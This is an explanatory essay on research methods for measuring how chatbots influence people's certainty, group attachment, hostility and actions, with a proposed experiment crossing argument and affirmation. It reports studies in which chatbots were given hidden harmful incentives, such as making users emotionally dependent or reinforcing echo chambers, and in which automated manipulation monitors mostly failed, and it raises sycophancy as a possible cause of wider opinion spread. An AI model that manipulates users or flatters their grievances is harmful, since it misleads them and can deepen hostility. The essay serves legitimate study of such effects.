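Attitude certainty consists of clarity, the sense of knowing what one's attitude is, and correctness, the sense that the attitude is right. *Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion*, a study of how people defend their views, measured clarity with four questions and correctness with three, such as how certain people were that theirs was "the correct attitude to have". People answered from 1 (not certain at all) to 9 (very certain). Alpha was 0.96 for clarity and 0.83 for correctness.

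Blankenship, Kane and Machacek (2022), in *Values and attitude certainty*, cite earlier findings that people become clearer about their attitude when they express it repeatedly or when someone listens to them, and feel surer that it is correct when they learn that others agree. A chatbot that lets the steelworker talk might therefore make him clearer about his attitude, while one that tells him every steel town feels the same might make him feel surer that it is correct.

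In one of their own experiments, 150 American students read an editorial against civil rights policies, supposedly as part of a study of reading skills, and wrote down their thoughts about it. The researchers then told them that a computer had analysed how far these thoughts came from their important values. Half the students received a score of 2 out of 10 and half received 9, whatever they had written. They then gave these average ratings, on scales from 1 to 9:

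| Measure | Told 2 out of 10 | Told 9 out of 10 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable attitude to civil rights policies | 5.82 | 6.00 | 0.42 |
| Overall certainty | 5.59 | 6.20 | 0.04 |
| Clarity | 5.64 | 6.57 | 0.002 |
| Correctness | 5.20 | 5.64 | 0.09 |
| Feeling of having resisted the editorial | 5.09 | 6.02 | below 0.001 |
| Willingness to discuss the view or sign a petition | 4.88 | 5.62 | 0.03 |

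The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the scores had no effect. A test that measured only opinion shift would have found no effect here, although the students with high scores were clearer about their attitude and felt they had resisted the editorial better. In an earlier experiment with 190 students, a high score raised clarity above the level of a group that received no score, but a low score did not reduce clarity below that level.

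This is good evidence that confirming the values behind an attitude can strengthen it without changing the person's position. But the students were about 19 years old, were not selected for having a grievance, and only predicted what they would do.

Researchers measure moral conviction by asking how much an attitude is "a reflection of your core moral beliefs and convictions" or "connected to your beliefs about fundamental right and wrong", on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "very much". Across the studies in *Moral and religious convictions*, versions with several questions had alphas from 0.71 to 0.90.

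Moral conviction is worth measuring separately from certainty. *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction* (Novak and Skitka, 2025) describes an experiment in which students discussed the torture of suspected terrorists with a group that unanimously disagreed with them. Students with strong moral convictions about it were less likely to give in, even after the researchers controlled for other signs of attitude strength.

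Three studies by Novak and Skitka, with American and Indian participants, suggest that moral conviction is also a poor measure of group loyalty. Participants held an attitude with more moral conviction if they thought it expressed who they were as individuals, but whether they thought it expressed their group membership made no separate difference.

### Attachment to a group

Psychologists distinguish group identification, the sense of belonging to a group, from identity fusion, a feeling of being one with it. Gómez, Buhrmester and colleagues (2011), in *On the Nature of Identity Fusion*, developed a fusion scale of seven statements, including "I am one with my country" and "I make my country strong", which people rate from 0 to 6. They compared it with an older measure, in which people choose one of five pictures of a small circle (the self) and a large one (the group), and with a six-statement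 identification scale. In all, 620 Spanish students completed all three measures twice, six months apart:

| Measure | Alpha | Correlation after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Seven statements on fusion | 0.82 to 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Choice of picture | None (one question) | 0.56 |
| Six statements on identification | 0.76 to 0.78 | 0.44 |

The seven statements are the best choice for a long survey. They also predicted willingness to fight and die for Spain six months later better than identification did. For the steelworker, researchers would replace "my country" with "steelworkers" and recheck the reliability. A newer version of the pictures, the Dynamic Identity Fusion Index, lets people drag the small circle into the large one and records the overlap from 0 to 1. *Willingness to sacrifice among convicted Islamist terrorists versus violent gang members* used this index in prisons. The researchers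 avoided their usual questions on sacred values because offers to trade religious values for money had insulted and angered prisoners.

A stable scale can still detect change. *Feeling Understood Fosters Identity Fusion* (Gómez, Vázquez and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which some Spaniards were told that a group of Spanish psychologists saw them much as they saw themselves. The others read that their results were delayed. In the first experiment, with 109 people, fusion with Spain averaged 2.65 out of 6 among those who received the confirmation and 2.06 among the rest. Willingness to fight and die for the country averaged 1.15 and 0.60, also out of 6.

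The second experiment compared the fusion of 209 people with measurements taken four months earlier. Fusion rose from 2.29 to 2.84 among those who received confirmation and fell from 2.20 to 1.92 among the others. Feeling understood by members of a group therefore seems to bring people closer to the group, without any argument for it. Disappointment among those who had to wait for their results may explain part of the difference, and the researchers did not preregister the experiments (publish their plans in advance). It is unclear whether a chatbot that belongs to no group would have the same effect.

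### Hostility and willingness to act

To measure hostility, researchers can reuse the questions from Bail's Twitter study, in which people rated the other side from 0 to 100 and said whether they would mind having its supporters as colleagues or relatives. Alpha can't be calculated for a single rating, so researchers can only check its reliability by asking again. A harsher scale, used in *Cognitive Inflexibility Predicts Extremist Attitudes*, has five statements about fighting for the group, such as "I would help others get revenge on someone who insulted the United Kingdom". Its alpha was 0.82, but it combines loyalty with hostility, and most people would probably disagree with the statements so strongly that a small change would not show.

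Willingness to act is easier to measure. *The Importance of Protesters’ Morals* asked people how likely they were to take part in seven forms of political action. Alpha was 0.71 for the four conventional forms and 0.80 for the three unconventional ones. A test should also include a real choice, such as whether to sign a petition that requires a name and email address, or whether to donate money. *How shared suffering bonded Britons witnessing the Queen’s funeral* asked participants how much of a £15 payment they would give to a charity supporting the monarchy. The charity was fictional and nobody lost any money, but participants did not know this when they answered.

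### Counter-evidence and later weeks

The students who read the editorial on civil rights rated how well they had resisted it on a three-question scale with an alpha of 0.75. But people can feel they resisted an editorial even if it changed their views. A direct test would have everyone rate the tariff after the conversation, read fair evidence against their view, and rate the tariff again.

The size of that movement is a noisy measure because it contains the errors of both ratings. If each rating has a reliability of $\rho$ and the two ratings have a correlation of $r$, the reliability of the difference between them is

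$$\rho_D = \frac{\rho - r}{1 - r} .$$

If measurements of belief before and after a conversation each have a reliability of 0.9 and correlate at 0.8, the reliability of the difference between them is only 0.5. Researchers can still compare group averages, but they need many participants. For an ideal reasoner, the steelworker's affirmation reduced the effect of a later counter-argument by about 2 points. If people's changes in belief had a standard deviation of 15 points, an experiment would need about 880 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small.

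Researchers measure persistence by repeating the same questions after a month or more. Chatbots' effects on policy opinions fade considerably over that time, but effects on certainty or group attachment might last longer. Psychologists have described fusion as almost irreversible, although the title of one recent study, *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever*, suggests otherwise. Some participants will also drop out, as 63 of 310 did in the four-month study of feeling understood. If people who enjoyed an affirming chatbot are more likely to return, the remaining groups will no longer be comparable.

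### Crossing arguments with affirmation

The following design is a proposal. It varies new arguments and affirmation separately, so that researchers can estimate the effect of each.

1. Several weeks beforehand, in an apparently unrelated survey, people rate the tariff among other issues and answer the scales on attitude strength and group attachment.
2. Researchers divide them into supporters, opponents and people near the middle. Within each of these groups, a computer randomly assigns everyone to one of four chatbots.
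3. All four chatbots discuss the tariff for the same length of time. One gives arguments for it, one affirms the person's group and grievance without any arguments, one does both, and one does neither.
4. Everyone answers the scales again and can sign a real petition for or against the tariff.
5. Everyone reads fair evidence against their own view and rates the tariff once more.
6. The researchers repeat the scales at least a month later.

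The chatbot that does neither should still talk about the tariff, so that the effect of being reminded of the issue does not count as persuasion. The control conversations in the experiment on real petitions did not discuss the issue being tested. Researchers should also count the factual claims in each conversation, because an affirming chatbot can easily make arguments too.

The design separates people by starting view because the same chatbot would mean different things to supporters and opponents of the tariff. If it affirms the steelworker and argues for the tariff, he gets agreement and reasons for his view. The shopkeeper might hear that small businesses are right to feel ignored, followed by arguments against her position, which is closer to what self-affirmation researchers recommend. Reporting the groups separately also keeps opposite shifts from cancelling out. Within each group,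 researchers can report strengthening and flipping as Google DeepMind did. They can also track the gap between supporters and opponents.

Suppose the experiment produced these invented results:

| | Neither | Argument only | Affirmation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean opinion of the tariff (0–100) | 50 | 58 | 50 | 57 |
| Signed a petition | 20% | 24% | 32% | 40% |

The effect of argument is its average effect with and without affirmation, and the effect of affirmation is its average effect with and without argument:

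| | Effect of argument | Effect of affirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | $\tfrac12[(58-50)+(57-50)] = 7.5$ | $\tfrac12[(50-50)+(57-58)] = -0.5$ |
| Signing | $\tfrac12[(24-20)+(40-32)] = 6$ | $\tfrac12[(32-20)+(40-24)] = 14$ |

Affirmation would have produced more than twice as many extra signatures as argument, but a researcher who looked only at opinion would conclude that arguments persuade people and affirmation has no effect.

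The two may also strengthen each other. Affirmation raises signing by 12 points without arguments and by 16 with them, an interaction of 4 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed for each chatbot is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \sum p(1-p)}{0.04^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.80}{0.0016} \approx 3{,}900,$$

where the sum runs over the four signing rates. That is nearly 16,000 people in all. By contrast, about 80 people per chatbot would be enough to detect the 14-point effect of affirmation. An interaction needs four times as many people as an average effect of the same size, and here it is also much smaller.

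The interaction also depends on how researchers express it. In relative terms, affirmation has almost the same effect with or without arguments: it makes people 1.67 times as likely to sign when they receive arguments and 1.60 times as likely when they don't. A study with a limited budget should focus on the average effects.

Real effects of affirmation may be far smaller than 14 points. In the closest experiment, by Rathje's team, agreement without facts made people's opinions no more extreme than disagreement without facts did. But a small effect on opinion is consistent with the invented results, and that experiment did not test whether people would sign anything.

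### Existing tests beyond a final opinion

Three recent projects provide parts of this design. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) introduced PersuasionTrace, a system that asks people for their belief after every message from a chatbot. In the main experiments, GPT-5 sent four messages on statements such as "Social media are making people stupid". The researchers analysed 84 people's answers in detail. Of these people, 44 moved by an average of about 4 points, while the other 40 moved by about 44 points, mostly early on, and then drifted partly back. The average across all 84 was about 23 points, which was not typical of either group.

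These may not be two real types of people, because the method divides any set of answers into clusters, and the researchers acknowledge that the split mostly reflects how far people moved overall. Frequent questions may also make people stick to their earlier answers. More importantly for affirmation, GPT-5 argued for a statement if a person had rated it at 50 or below and against it otherwise, so it never took the side a person already leaned towards. With a different instruction, the same system could ask people how certain they are after each message and show whether their certainty rises when a chatbot starts to agree with them. Some participants should answer only at the beginning and end, to show whether the repeated questions have an effect.

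*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) presents PUPPET, an experiment on ordinary requests for advice. In it, 1,035 people in the US and the UK asked GPT-4o about matters such as loneliness, investing or overwork. Some versions of the chatbot had a harmful hidden incentive, such as making the user emotionally dependent, some had a hidden incentive meant to help the user, and others had none. The researchers also varied whether the chatbot used personal information. Participants rated a related belief and their confidence, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation.

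Shen and colleagues then tested whether automated checks for manipulation could identify the conversations that had moved people most. Almost none could, and the best, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14 with the size of the belief change. Language models that tried to predict the change directly reached correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.5. People's ratings varied a lot for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, which would weaken any correlation, but the result is still a reason not to judge influence from transcripts alone.

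PUPPET measured confidence, which many experiments leave out. Some of its harmful incentives were to reinforce echo chambers or encourage reliance on the chatbot. But its main results concern belief, it lasted one session, and it did not measure what people did afterwards.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) addresses the different problem of telling desirable influence from undesirable influence. It uses deliberative polls as its standard. In these polls, a random sample of citizens gives its opinions, reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and then gives its opinions again. The researchers had 4,088 Americans talk with one of six chatbots, either about 65 policy proposals from earlier polls or about travel. The chatbots had no instructions to persuade anyone.

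On average, the chatbots and the polls moved opinions in similar directions. However, opinions spread out by about 0.1 points on a 0-to-10 scale after the chatbot conversations, whereas deliberation had brought them closer together by 0.13. The increase was not significantly different from the change in the control group (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain the wider spread, since chatbots contradict people less than fellow citizens do, but they did not test this.

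The standard has limits, because somebody has to choose the experts and briefing material, old polls go out of date, and a chatbot might sometimes inform people better than a poll does. It also applies only to opinions, though researchers could extend it by asking participants in future deliberative polls how certain they are and how they feel about the other side. If deliberation makes people less hostile and chatbots make them more hostile, that would be a reason for concern even if both moved opinions in the same direction.

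### A criterion for harm

Affirmation often comforts people, or gives them recognition that they have been denied. A test that counted every effect as damage would classify the support of good friends and trade unions as harmful, along with the influence of manipulative chatbots. Newson, Cunliffe and Whitehouse (2025), in *Fusing concept to theory*, call identity fusion with a group "neither good nor bad", because the same loyalty can lead to violence or to peaceful help for others. Novak and Skitka cite research that similarly links moral conviction both to volunteering and to acceptance of violence for a cause.

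Researchers therefore need to decide in advance which effects count as harm. One reasonable criterion would include three:

- People become worse at telling sound evidence from flawed evidence.
- They become more willing to hurt other people or shut them out.
- They take an action that they reverse after learning how the chatbot was instructed.

A rise in certainty, moral conviction or group attachment would not be enough to show harm, and neither would a signature. To test the first effect, researchers would need to add reports with serious errors to the fair evidence in the basic design. Rejecting a careless report on tariffs does the steelworker no harm, but he is worse off if affirmation makes him reject careful and careless reports alike. To test the last effect, researchers could explain the experiment fully and then offer to remove people's signatures.

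Researchers should also record benefits, such as comfort and a feeling of being understood. How much comfort would justify a small increase in hostility is a judgment that measurement can't settle, but if benefits and hostility are reported separately, readers can see what people disagree about.

### Chance findings and guesses about the purpose

With seven outcomes, researchers have more opportunities to find something by chance. If affirmation had no effect and the outcomes were independent, the probability of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be

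$$1 - 0.95^7 \approx 0.30 .$$

Testing each outcome separately among supporters, opponents and people in the middle would raise the chance of at least one false positive to about 66%. The true risk would be somewhat lower because the outcomes are related, but still high.

When a test measures several outcomes, it is best to choose one main outcome in advance, such as signing the petition, and apply a stricter standard to the rest. Under Holm's method, researchers order the p-values from smallest to largest. They compare the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value is above its threshold. In Blankenship and colleagues' experiment with 150 students, five of the eight outcomes were significant at the usual 0.05 level. Only clarity and the feeling of having resisted the editorial would pass Holm's test. Willingness to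 act would not, so its result needs to be replicated.

Participants may also guess what the researchers expect if they answer questions about certainty, are told that their anger is justified and then answer the same questions again. A cover story helps, as does asking the first set of questions in a separate survey weeks earlier. The petition could also come later, from a campaign group with no visible connection to the study. At the end, researchers should ask everyone what they thought the experiment was about and check whether those who guessed correctly responded differently. A correct guess may not remove the effect, since warning people that a chatbot might flatter them hardly changed its influence on how they saw a personal conflict.

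### Aggrieved participants and ethical limits

People who take surveys for money are not a good sample of people with a serious grievance. In Gómez and colleagues' 2011 paper, only about 20% of Americans typically counted as fused with their country, which the researchers said made it hard to recruit enough. At that rate, an experiment that needed 320 fused people to detect a 14-point effect would have to screen about 1,600 people. To detect the 4-point interaction among fused people alone, it would have to screen nearly 80,000.

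Researchers can find such people more quickly by going where they gather. More than 70% of the demonstrators surveyed for *The Radicalization of Brexit Activists* were fused with their campaign group. The presence of opposing activists may have raised that figure, and results from a demonstration might not apply to people at home. Field surveys also have to be short. *Anti-social behavior and soccer identities* measured fusion with a single picture and used three statements about fighting and dying for fellow fans (alpha = 0.77). To find people like the steelworker, a union branch or a town that has lost its mill would be a better place to recruit than a survey website. Researchers could perhaps save the long scales for people who agree to a later interview.

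The most serious objection is that researchers should not inflame real grievances to study the effects. PUPPET took some of the usual precautions by avoiding extreme topics, obtaining ethical approval for the deception and telling participants about the hidden incentive afterwards. These precautions may be too weak for people who are already angry, because an explanation at the end might not undo the effect.

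Simulated people are a safer way to start. In *Unsupported-Belief Reinforcement as a Reproducible Failure Boundary in Multi-Turn Conversational Systems*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues tested chatbots on nine invented characters in 12-turn conversations and measured how far the chatbots confirmed unsupported beliefs. This method can identify dangerous replies before any person sees them, but it can't show what effects those replies would have. The simulated participants in PersuasionTrace change their beliefs, and a language model judged the best version about as humanlike as real participants. However, Moore and colleagues did not try to model trust or threats to identity, which are probably central to affirmation.

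A better solution is to take affirmation away instead of adding it. Many people already use chatbots that tend to agree with them. Researchers could randomly assign some of these users to a version that stays friendly but does not endorse grievances, and leave the others with the ordinary one. Nobody would hear more affirmation than usual, so the steelworker could take part without anyone trying to make him angrier, and participants in both groups could stop at any time. The experiment could not measure the effect of a chatbot designed to stir up anger, and taking support away from someone in distress would carry its own risk. But it would test the influence people actually encounter, over months if necessary.
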